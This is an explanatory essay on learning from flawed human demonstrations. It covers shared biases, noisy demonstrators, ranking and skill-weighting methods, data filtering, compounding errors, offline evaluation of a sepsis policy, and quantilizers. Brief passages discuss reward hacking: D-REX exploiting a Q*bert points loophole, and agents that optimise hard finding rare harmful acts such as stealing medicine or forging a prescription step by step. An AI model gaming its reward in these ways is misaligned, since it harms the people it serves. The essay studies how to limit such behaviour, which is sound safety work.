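Suppose a hospital records nurses giving out medicine so that a robot can learn to help. A nurse who knows the procedure may still pick up the wrong tray and put it back. She probably won't repeat this slip on the next dose. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses retries to find such slips in robot demonstrations. If someone drops an object and picks it up again, the method gives the failed attempt less weight but still uses the rest of the demonstration.

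Some nurses also make more mistakes than others. Uneven skill is a familiar problem in robotics, where several people may take turns steering a robot remotely. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) lists uneven skill, human error and operational constraints as sources of noise in the data collected this way.

A shared bias leads most people to make the same mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks and still finishes late. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, so most of a thousand such students might be late too. An observer who assumed that they had planned well could wrongly conclude that they like losing sleep and missing deadlines.

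Other contributors are careless or hostile. A worker paid per recording may rush through the task, and someone with a grudge may do it badly on purpose.

Finally, the recording may be wrong even when the person acts correctly. *AXIS* (2026) collects demonstrations from people who steer robots through a web browser, which can introduce jitter, stalled samples and corrupted records. Medical records have subtler faults. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) uses data on children connected to a machine that oxygenates their blood. The raw data don't give the times of the clinicians' interventions, so the researchers infer them from changes in the patient, such as a rise in arterial oxygen pressure from 50 to 100 mmHg. A child who improved unaided could therefore be recorded as treated, and a treatment that had no effect might not be recorded at all.

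### The same majority, right or wrong

Suppose each nurse independently does the right thing 80% of the time, and a designer takes the majority action from 11 records. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{11-k} \approx 0.988$$

Three records would give 89.6%. With 101 records, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion.

Now suppose that 80% of nurses believe the second check is pointless and always skip it. If the designer records 11 nurses chosen at random, the same calculation again gives 98.8%, but this is now the probability that the majority is wrong. With 101 nurses, the chance that the majority is right is below one in a billion. More data therefore makes the majority more reliable when the errors are random noise, but less reliable when most nurses share the same error. The designer cannot tell which case applies from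 a nine-to-two split alone.

Errors can also be partly shared. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the votes of $n$ people have correlation $\gamma$, their vote share is only as stable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent people. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. This only slows the majority down if each person is still more likely to be right than wrong. The harm is permanent if some circumstances push most people into error together. Suppose nurses are right 90% of the time on ordinary shifts but only 40% of the time on the one shift in ten that is short of staff. Their overall accuracy is 85%, better than in the first example. But however many nurses the designer records on a single shift, the majority will be wrong on about one shift in ten. Recording more shifts would help, and recording more nurses on the same shift would not.

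Complete agreement can even be a warning sign that people are following a common rule rather than judging independently. Suppose people decide independently in nine situations out of ten, with 80% accuracy, and all follow one common rule in the tenth. Eleven people deciding independently are all right only 8.6% of the time, while people following a common rule always agree, whether the rule is good or bad. If all eleven agree, the chance that they are following a rule is therefore $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.086)$, or about 56%. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI systems, keeps both explanations of agreement open and updates them as new judgements arrive. The most useful new judgements come from outside the group. On the ward, these might be reports of wrong doses that reached patients.

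Majority voting also assumes that everyone is equally reliable, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out. If six of eleven contributors are right 80% of the time and the other five are hostile and wrong 80% of the time, the majority is right only about 60% of the time. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) analyses crowds with such adversarial members. A designer who knew which five were hostile could reverse their answers and bring the majority's accuracy back to 98.8%. This works only for yes-or-no labels. A deliberately bad demonstration has no obvious opposite, so the designer can only discard it.

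### Learning from a ranking

One remedy is to ask someone which demonstrations are better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It cuts short clips from pairs of demonstrations and trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, so that the clip from the better demonstration gets the higher total. It uses the same formula as OSIL to compare clips, with reward in place of cost. If the network gives the better clip a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the formula gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.88. A new agent then uses reinforcement learning to maximise this reward.

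Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrators seem nearly optimal, so an agent trained on that reward tends to perform about as well as they did. If the demonstrations are ranked, the reward can be learned from what makes some better than others, and an agent trained on it can outperform the demonstrators.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, it averaged 221.3 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. When novice human players provided the demonstrations and these were ranked correctly, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

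Rankings can contain errors too. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated wrong answers for up to about 15% of pairs. The researchers also asked crowd workers to compare the Atari demonstrations and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These majority answers were only 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. If six workers were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority answer would be right about 98% of the time, leaving out ties. Independent workers would produce the lowest accuracy, 63%, if each were right only about 55% of the time, so the workers in that game were either close to guessing or many of them made the same mistakes.

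Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and gives this ranking to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In one of the eight, the game Q*bert, the agent used a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, the average improvement over the best demonstration across the Atari games was 39%.

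The researchers also proved a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than the sum of two errors. One measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the best behaviour, and the other is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, this second term is 2 points. A demonstrator who falls only 1 point short is therefore too good for the guarantee to apply.

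D-REX relies on the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. It fails, for example, when the people being imitated share a bias. If every nurse skips the second check, the clone skips it too, and a check appears only in runs where noise produces one. D-REX would then learn that checking is a sign of bad work. A human ranking would avoid this only if the person ranking the nurses valued the check. If a manager ranked the fastest rounds highest, and these had the fewest checks, T-REX could produce a robot that checked less often than any nurse.

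### Weighting people by skill

Another remedy is to keep all the demonstrations but give more weight to skilled people. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without asking anyone who is skilled. When there is a fixed list $A$ of possible actions, their method, ILEED, models person $i$ as

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

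where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\rho_i$ is the person's skill. At $\rho_i = 1$ the person follows the best policy, and at $\rho_i = 0$ they act at random. Skill can also vary with the situation. ILEED estimates the policy and everyone's skill together by finding the combination that makes the records most probable. People who often depart from the estimated policy get a low skill score, their records then count for less, and the policy moves closer to what the others do.

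The researchers tested ILEED on a robot arm that has to put a square nut on a rod. Six people had each supplied 50 demonstrations, and the dataset grouped them in pairs as better, okay and worse operators. The table compares ILEED with behaviour cloning that treats all the operators alike.

| Demonstrations used | Number | Success with cloning | Success with ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse operators | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
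| Better operators | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED raised the average success rate across all seven combinations of operators from 61.6% to 66.4%. Each result comes from only three training runs, so some of the individual differences may be due to chance. With all 300 demonstrations, ILEED had no advantage.

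ILEED requires a record of who gave each demonstration, which a hospital could usually keep. A more serious limitation is that it treats low skill as randomness. Suppose eight nurses always skip the check, two always perform it, and each contributes ten records. The model must treat 20 records as random choices between two actions if skipping is the best policy, and 80 if checking is. The first explanation is $2^{60}$ times as probable, so ILEED would learn to skip the check and would classify the two careful nurses as having no skill. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and plan to consider errors other than noise.

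### Modelling the bias

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases directly. They trained a neural network to predict how a person acts, given the person's goal and a map of the environment. They then held this model of the person's planning fixed and searched for the reward that best explained the person's behaviour on new maps.

The maps were small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares, and all the people were simulated. Some, for example, were overconfident about where their next step would take them, and others planned only a few steps ahead. Each type also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann choices. The researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent could collect if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward.

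| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes perfect choice | Network, assumes perfect choice | Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | Network that learned the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 8.7% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |

Learning the bias gave the best average result, but the exact planner did much better for the overconfident person without noise, even though its assumption was wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square has revealed most of what an agent needs to know. They conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network was larger than the gain from learning the bias, and they recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about people.

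The network in the last column first needed training on 7,000 examples in which the person's goal was known. Another version averaged 86.4% without known goals, but it started from the assumption that people are nearly rational. Without that starting assumption it got only 2.6%, as one might expect, since one can't tell goals from mistakes by behaviour alone.

Known goals are sometimes easy to find. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions earlier work that assumed nobody wants to hit an obstacle and used this to estimate people's skill at a driving task. A hospital could similarly assume that no nurse wants to give a patient the wrong medicine.

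A less ambitious approach is to adjust the Boltzmann coefficient $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from the best choice as the same kind of noise, and proposes varying it so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a person picks an option worth 2 points more than the alternative only 55% of the time, so the choice is weak evidence about what they want. The designer still needs a way to tell which choices are likely to reflect a bias.

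Biases can occasionally make people's behaviour more informative about their goals. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever their goal is, so an observer can't infer the goal from their route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns where it is.

### What newer methods need in advance

Recent work in robotics mostly tries to find the bad demonstrations automatically. *RoboDrop* (2026) scores each demonstration by whether training on it would change the robot's policy in a similar way to clean data from the same task. The researchers tested it on demonstrations from people steering real robots, which contained naturally occurring errors. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised the average success rate over four tasks from 35% to 63.75% (from 28 to 51 successes in 80 attempts). But such methods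 depend on examples that someone already trusts. *Quality over Quantity* scores demonstrations by their influence on a set of validation examples, so if those came from nurses who skip the check, the careful nurses would probably score badly.

Other methods rely on different sources to judge the demonstrations. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) can work without a separate set of expert demonstrations, but it needs verbal labels that mark individual actions as good or bad. *SARM* (2025) weights robot demonstrations with a reward model already trained on video.

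*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) found that in medicine and education, adding poorer records without ranking them by quality made the learned policies worse. By contrast, adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones raised the robot arm's success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%. Perhaps the worse operators were trying to do the same thing as the better ones, whereas clinicians and students with poor results may have followed different strategies.

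Ranking medical records by how the patients fared is also risky, because the sickest patients often receive the strongest treatment and still do badly. Such a ranking could penalise the doctors who treated them correctly. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, warns that doctors' behaviour, hospital practice and the selection of patients for treatment all distort medical records.

### What a filter throws away

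The simplest way to clean data is to remove whatever looks unusual, as Quixote did with sentences that matched no other story. *Physical Words* (2026) checks robot demonstrations for sudden jumps, unusual lengths and long periods without movement. Its thresholds start from the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, and the researchers then adjust them by hand. *AXIS* rejects recordings in which the change in the robot's state exceeds a preset limit on what is plausible. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work linked a policy's success to how abruptly acceleration changes (jerk) in its demonstrations.

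These checks are sensible for a robot arm in a laboratory, but on a road, a driver who brakes for a child also produces a sudden jump with a lot of jerk. Suppose a designer has 100,000 driving records, of which 900 contain sensor faults and 100 contain correct emergency stops, and all 1,000 are more abrupt than the rest. A filter that drops the most abrupt 1% removes every fault and every emergency stop. The remaining data are cleaner by most measures, but they contain no emergency stops for a car to learn from. The difficult scenes that Waymo's raters judged make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, so a 1% cut is large enough to remove all of them.

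The usual tests are unlikely to reveal the loss. If emergencies make up one test scene in 1,000, failing all of them lowers the average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and removing the faulty records could easily raise it by more.

More detailed filtering doesn't necessarily help. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) divided robot tasks into phases and scored each phase with the measure that worked best for it. In three tasks, this was never the best of the three strategies compared, and it was the worst in two. The paper recommends finding a single measure that responds to the actual defect. For emergency braking, such a measure would have to account for the situation as well as the action, because braking hard on an empty road suggests a fault, and so does continuing smoothly when a child is in the way.

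*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) argues for the opposite of filtering, which is to train a self-driving system on rare, critical events more often than they occur. This preserves examples of emergency stops, but if abrupt movement makes an event count as more critical, it also increases the share of sensor faults in the training data. Removing near-duplicates is safer. *Physical Words* keeps at most two demonstrations from any group with nearly identical movements, so rare behaviour makes up a larger share of the data.

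A designer can also have someone review the records the filter removed. Reviewing the 1,000 abrupt driving records would take about 17 hours at one minute each.

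## Situations the human data do not cover

The argument for learning from ordinary conduct assumes that the records include the situations in which an agent could do serious harm. Some of those situations are missing for reasons that more recording won't fix. Reviewing the records that a filter removed can recover an emergency stop only if a driver made one while the cameras were running.

### Why a situation is missing

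A situation may be missing from the data because it is rare. A hospital that records its nurses for a month may not capture a fire on the ward, or a patient with a severe allergy to a common drug. An agent that takes over the nurses' work will face such events about as often as they did, and a long enough recording will include some.

People also avoid some situations because they are dangerous. No competent nurse knowingly gives ten times the prescribed dose, so the records don't show what happens after such a dose or how to treat the patient. Recording more nurses barely helps, because they all avoid the overdose for the same reason.

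Other situations arise only because the agent is there, so recordings of people can't contain them, however long the recordings run. A delivery robot may stop in a doorway and block a trolley on its way to an emergency. A program that orders medicine for every ward could use up the hospital's stock of a drug in one morning, which no single nurse could do. An agent's small errors can also lead it into situations that no person would have reached.

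### What ten thousand records rule out

For rare events, a designer can calculate how much reassurance the records offer. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 independent records of nurses giving medicine, and none contains a severe allergic reaction. If a reaction has probability $p$ in each record, the chance that all $n$ records miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

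$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reaction never appears in the records of 10,000 doses, we can be 95% confident only that it occurs no more than about once in 3,300 doses. A hospital that gives 1,000 doses a day may still see it up to about twice a week. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of doses, and statisticians call it the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with the same confidence that the reaction happens less than once in 100,000 doses, the hospital would need records of 300,000 doses without one.

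The rule requires independent records. If the 10,000 records come from 50 nurses, and an event depends entirely on a nurse's habits, the hospital has only 50 independent observations. The upper limit is then 3 in 50, or 6% of nurses.

Shaping rewards from human data also assumes that the agent will encounter situations as often as the people did. If 10,000 records contain no tenfold overdoses, that is good evidence that nurses rarely give them, but it is no evidence of how often a learning agent would try one.

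### How small errors lead off the record

Supervised learning normally assumes that new cases resemble the training cases. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it observes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its errors can therefore compound, and gave a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

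Suppose a delivery robot clones hospital porters and chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is somewhere the porters go. After its first wrong choice it may be facing a wall at an angle no porter ever did, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The chance of having made an error by step $t$ is about $t\varepsilon$, and adding this up over $T$ steps gives about $T^2\varepsilon/2$ bad steps. The general bound is

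$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, with a maximum of 1 per step, $\pi$ is the clone and $\pi^*$ is the person it copies.

A robot that errs on average on one step in 1,000 and never recovers loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step errand on average. On a 1,000-step errand, which is ten times as long, it loses about 368 steps, or 75 times as many. A robot that recovered immediately from every error would lose an average of 0.1 steps on the shorter errand and 1 step on the longer one.

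More demonstrations may not fill these gaps. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to imitate a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Additional laps from the person didn't reduce the number of times the program fell off, because most of the laps were very similar and the program could learn little from them about recovering from its own mistakes.

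Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing records in rounds.

1. Clone the expert from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. The researchers also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a simple clone that ended up right against one often stayed there. With DAgger, the clone got stuck in early rounds, was trained on the expert's actions for those positions, and learned to get out.

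DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert can repair a mistake. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The clone's expected cost is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$ above the expert's, where $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the clone itself reaches. If a porter could put the robot back on course at a cost of two steps, the extra cost over 1,000 steps would be about 2, while the older bound allows 1,000. But some actions can't be undone. If a robot gives a patient the wrong drug, even an excellent doctor may have no good options left. In such cases $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage over the older bound disappears.

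The procedure also lets an unfinished policy act. When the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track, but a hospital can't reset a patient that way after a harmful treatment decision.

### When cloning does better than the bound

The bound describes a worst case, and later work shows that it is sometimes too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss described in the first section, instead of a simple count of wrong actions. With this loss, $n$ demonstrations limit the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the clone comes from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected return then falls short of the expert's by no more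 than

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward for a run. The length of the task doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of $R$, whether the run has ten steps or ten thousand.

In Foster and colleagues' tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall likewise didn't grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complicated policy. The result also requires the policy to reuse what it learns from one step to the next, as most neural networks do. If the expert's behaviour varies at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length.

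This result is reassuring about drifting but much less so about rare harm, because the guarantee concerns an average over runs and improves only in proportion to the number of demonstrations, as with the rule of three. In the example above, reducing the shortfall to one part in 100,000 of $R$ would take about 8.5 million demonstrations.

Whether the clone can represent the expert's policy also matters. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this with language models that learned to solve mathematical problems from a teacher's answers. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's starting model, copying its answers was enough to match it, and querying the teacher about the student's own attempts, much as DAgger does, added nothing. When the teacher was a far stronger model, the student that copied its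 answers fell well short of it. The paper's explanation is that an expert may rarely produce the solutions that a limited student could learn. For example, people who lift a box with two hands leave few records of how to lift it with one arm.

Random errors in the demonstrations make the problem even worse. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered a learner that has to match a good expert but sees only demonstrations in which that expert sometimes makes random errors. If 5% of steps are wrong, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations and 0.0035% of 200-step ones are free of errors. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with length. If the learner can instead query the same unreliable expert about the situations it reaches, and knows how the errors are generated, the number grows at most with the square of the length.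 However, queries wouldn't correct an error that the expert makes every time, such as always skipping the second check.

All this assumes the agent picks from a list of separate actions. A robot arm or a steering wheel moves continuously, so the clone's movement is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances would otherwise die away. If an error of 1 millimetre grew by 10% at each step, it would be almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

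The proof covers simple, smooth policies. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex ones, including some that commit to several movements at a time, did better on their test system. Better data can also help, because plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough to surround the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes up both ideas. To collect such varied data, a driving instructor might deliberately start some recordings with the car near the edge of its lane, but nobody would deliberately bring a patient near death to record the treatment.

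### What each method does without records

An agent still has to act in situations the data don't cover. Its behaviour there depends on the method, and often on a default that nobody chose deliberately.

| Method | Effect where there are no records | What then guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | Every action gets equal probability, so there is usually no bonus or penalty | The task reward alone |
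| Story rewards, as in Quixote | Any action that doesn't match the next event in a story costs a point | The way back to the plot |
| Cloned policy | The model extrapolates from records that look similar to it | The model's guess |
| Anchor policy | The agent pays for departing from the extrapolated prediction | The task reward and the guess together |
| Constraint inference with a penalty for each limit | Places that people had little reason to visit stay open | The task reward alone |
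| SafeQIL | States unlike the demonstrations carry a penalty | The way back to familiar states |

Ethics shaping could penalize an agent even in a situation the human data do not cover, if the agent can choose among many actions. The simulated bank robbery has 97 actions, so Wu and Lin's formula would give each a probability of only about 1%. If that is below the penalty threshold, the agent would lose points for whichever actions it preferred.

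In situations the human data do not cover, an anchor may be more misleading than no signal, because a neural network produces a definite-looking prediction for any input. If a ward fills with smoke, the anchor might predict that people carry on with the medicine round, because they did so in every record with the same beds and time of day. Training can also steer an agent towards situations where a wrong prediction raises the reward.

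Permitting or forbidding everything unfamiliar doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose porters never use a fire exit because it is on the longest route. A robot that avoids unfamiliar places may stay in a burning corridor. A robot that treats them as open may leave through the exit, but it may also enter a radiation room that no porter had any reason to visit.

### Treating sepsis from old records

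Hospitals have large archives of clinicians' decisions, including many about patients who were close to death. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used such records to train a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It was trained to maximise survival, using the results of the different treatments clinicians had given, rather than simply to copy clinicians.

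A designer can't safely find out whether such a policy works by trying it on patients, so the first test has to use old records. The usual method gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have chosen. If $P_H$ is the clinicians' policy and $\pi$ is the new one, a patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_H(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The more a new policy differs from normal practice, the fewer patient records can be used to test it. If the policy always makes one definite choice, a single different decision by the clinician reduces the patient's weight to zero. With a decision every four hours, three days of treatment contain 18 decisions. If clinicians agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each decision, only about 180 of 10,000 patients (1.8%) match it throughout. At 50% agreement, the expected number is 0.04.

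Data from those 180 patients also can't rule out rare harm. If none of them had a particular complication, up to one patient in 60 might still have it, by the rule of three. If clinicians never gave a certain dose in a certain condition, $P_H$ is zero and the formula can't evaluate that choice. A designer can make the estimate more reliable by restricting the policy to doses that clinicians gave fairly often, but this also keeps the policy close to existing practice.

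Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's choices. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a policy may more easily match the doses given to patients whose illness takes an ordinary course, and those patients may also be more likely to survive whatever dose they receive.

A related problem arises when clinicians act on something they never write down. Suppose a drug helps 1,000 gravely ill patients and harms 1,000 others. A doctor can tell who is gravely ill from the colour of their skin, but the record doesn't mention skin.

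| | Gravely ill | Less ill | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 360 of 900 died (40%) | 10 of 100 died (10%) | 370 of 1,000 died (37%) |
| Untreated | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 95 of 1,000 died (9.5%) |

In the record, treatment appears to almost quadruple the death rate. A policy that learned from these outcomes would never give the drug, and 550 of the 2,000 patients would die, compared with 465 under the doctors. Because the doctors treated half of all patients, a clone would treat half at random, and about 525 would die.

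This dataset has no gap by the usual measures, since it contains a thousand treated and a thousand untreated patients whose records look alike. Ten times as many records would give the same percentages. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, because a policy without access to skin colour can't represent what the doctors do. Sriraman and colleagues mention the same mismatch in robotics, where a human demonstrator may sense more than the robot can.

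The hospital could start recording skin colour, if someone realised it mattered. It could also run a trial that assigns treatment at random, so that what patients receive doesn't depend on how ill they are. But a trial can only include doses that clinicians consider reasonable, and the effects of unreasonable doses would remain unknown.

### Asking, stopping and simulating

An agent could stop and ask a person whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation, provided it can recognise one. Suppose a robot gives 10,000 doses, three of them in circumstances unlike any in the records. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones would produce about 103 questions, of which about 100 would be unnecessary. Nurses might start approving them without looking, as happened with the second check. The person may also have no experience of the situation, or no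 time to answer, since a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres during a five-second explanation.

An agent can safely stop and wait only if its surroundings stay safe in the meantime. On Simchowitz and colleagues' test system, doing nothing caused larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones later, because the system settled down by itself. A robot waiting in an empty corridor is in a similar position, but a patient with untreated sepsis gets worse, and a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger.

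Simulation lets an agent experience the dangers that people avoid. *SafeMimic*, by Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), uses simulation to supply what a human demonstration leaves out. A robot watches one video of a person doing a household job, such as putting something in a refrigerator, then tries variations on the person's movements until it succeeds. It has to experiment because its body differs from the person's. Copying the movements directly never completed a task, and in six of the seven tasks tested, the robot had to use a different grip from the person's.

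The video shows what worked for a person but almost nothing about what would break the robot or the refrigerator. Bahety and colleagues therefore trained separate safety estimates in simulation, one for each type of failure, such as a collision, too much force or a lost grip. There, the robot could make random and deliberately distorted movements and fail without doing any damage. Before the real robot moves, it compares possible movements, judging each by its worst safety estimate. If every movement looks too risky, it reverses its last step and tries another way.

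| Method | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Copying the person's movements | 13.4% |
| Experimenting around them | 14.2% |
| Imitation of safe simulated actions | 10.8% |
| Imitation of successful simulated runs | 9.5% |
| Copying, with safety estimates | 0.5% |
| Experimenting, with safety estimates (SafeMimic) | 0.6% |

The policies in the middle rows learned from the same simulated data, with the unsafe actions or unsuccessful runs removed. Imitating only safe actions left the robot nearly as dangerous as before. It also needed the failures, labelled as such. The comparison isn't perfect, since the imitation policies controlled only some stages of each task, but the difference is large.

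A rate of 0.6% is still high when an action could hurt a person. If the risks were independent, there would be a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action in every 100. The estimates also rejected some safe movements, and SafeMimic's success rate was as low as 40% on the hardest tasks.

Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes must resemble the real ones, and that they had to list the types of failure in advance. Both conditions are easier to meet in a kitchen than on a hospital ward. Engineers know how rigid objects collide, but a simulator of patients would have to learn much of its behaviour from the same patient records, and would be least reliable for doses that clinicians never give. Even in a kitchen, reversing the last step can't restore something the robot has dropped, and it would achieve nothing after a wrong injection.

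## What happens when the agent optimises against the human model

Simulation can fill gaps in human data, but an agent could still misuse data that had no gaps. A human model gives some probability to acts that people hardly ever commit, and a few of those acts may earn a lot of reward. An agent trained hard enough will tend to find them. The harm depends on how much more likely the agent can become to commit such an act than a person is.

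### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent with a strict limit of this kind, called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer can start from the actions people might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these by expected reward, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random. At $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the most rewarding action that any of them would take.

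No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is among people. If $D(a)$ is the human probability of an action, $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's and $c(a)$ is the harm the action does, which can't be negative, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose people sent to fetch medicine cause serious harm on one errand in 100,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would cause it on at most one errand in 1,000. The designer doesn't have to specify the harm, because the bound is the same for theft, poisoning or anything else. The risk reaches the bound only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%, as they might be when stealing is the fastest way to get the medicine.

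*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are one answer, but the quantilizer multiplies whatever risk they contain.

The bound applies to one choice from the distribution, so its effect depends on whether the agent chooses between whole plans or single steps. Suppose forging a prescription takes four steps, and one in ten of the people who reach each step would take it. People then complete the plan on one errand in 10,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses between whole plans completes it on at most one errand in 1,000. If it chooses each step separately, it could take every step with certainty and complete the forgery on every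 errand. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing between whole plans avoids the compounding but requires a model of how likely people are to carry out each plan, which is harder to learn than a model of their next action.

### When the bound helps and when it doesn't

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when the bound makes a quantilizer a good choice. Suppose the written reward omits something that can only subtract points, and people lose an average of $k$ points on it. A quantilizer then loses at most $k/q$ points on it. With $k = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, that is half a point, so the quantilizer must earn at least 0.45 points more written reward than people do before its guarantee is better than that of plain imitation.

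The guarantee weakens if the omitted part can also be good. Suppose half the medicine rounds on a ward are hurried and each do 10 points of unrecorded harm, while the other half are careful and each do 10 points of unrecorded good. These average to zero, so the nurses appear to lose nothing. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ and a reward for speed keeps only the hurried rounds and loses 10 points per round. Carey proves that if the omitted part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

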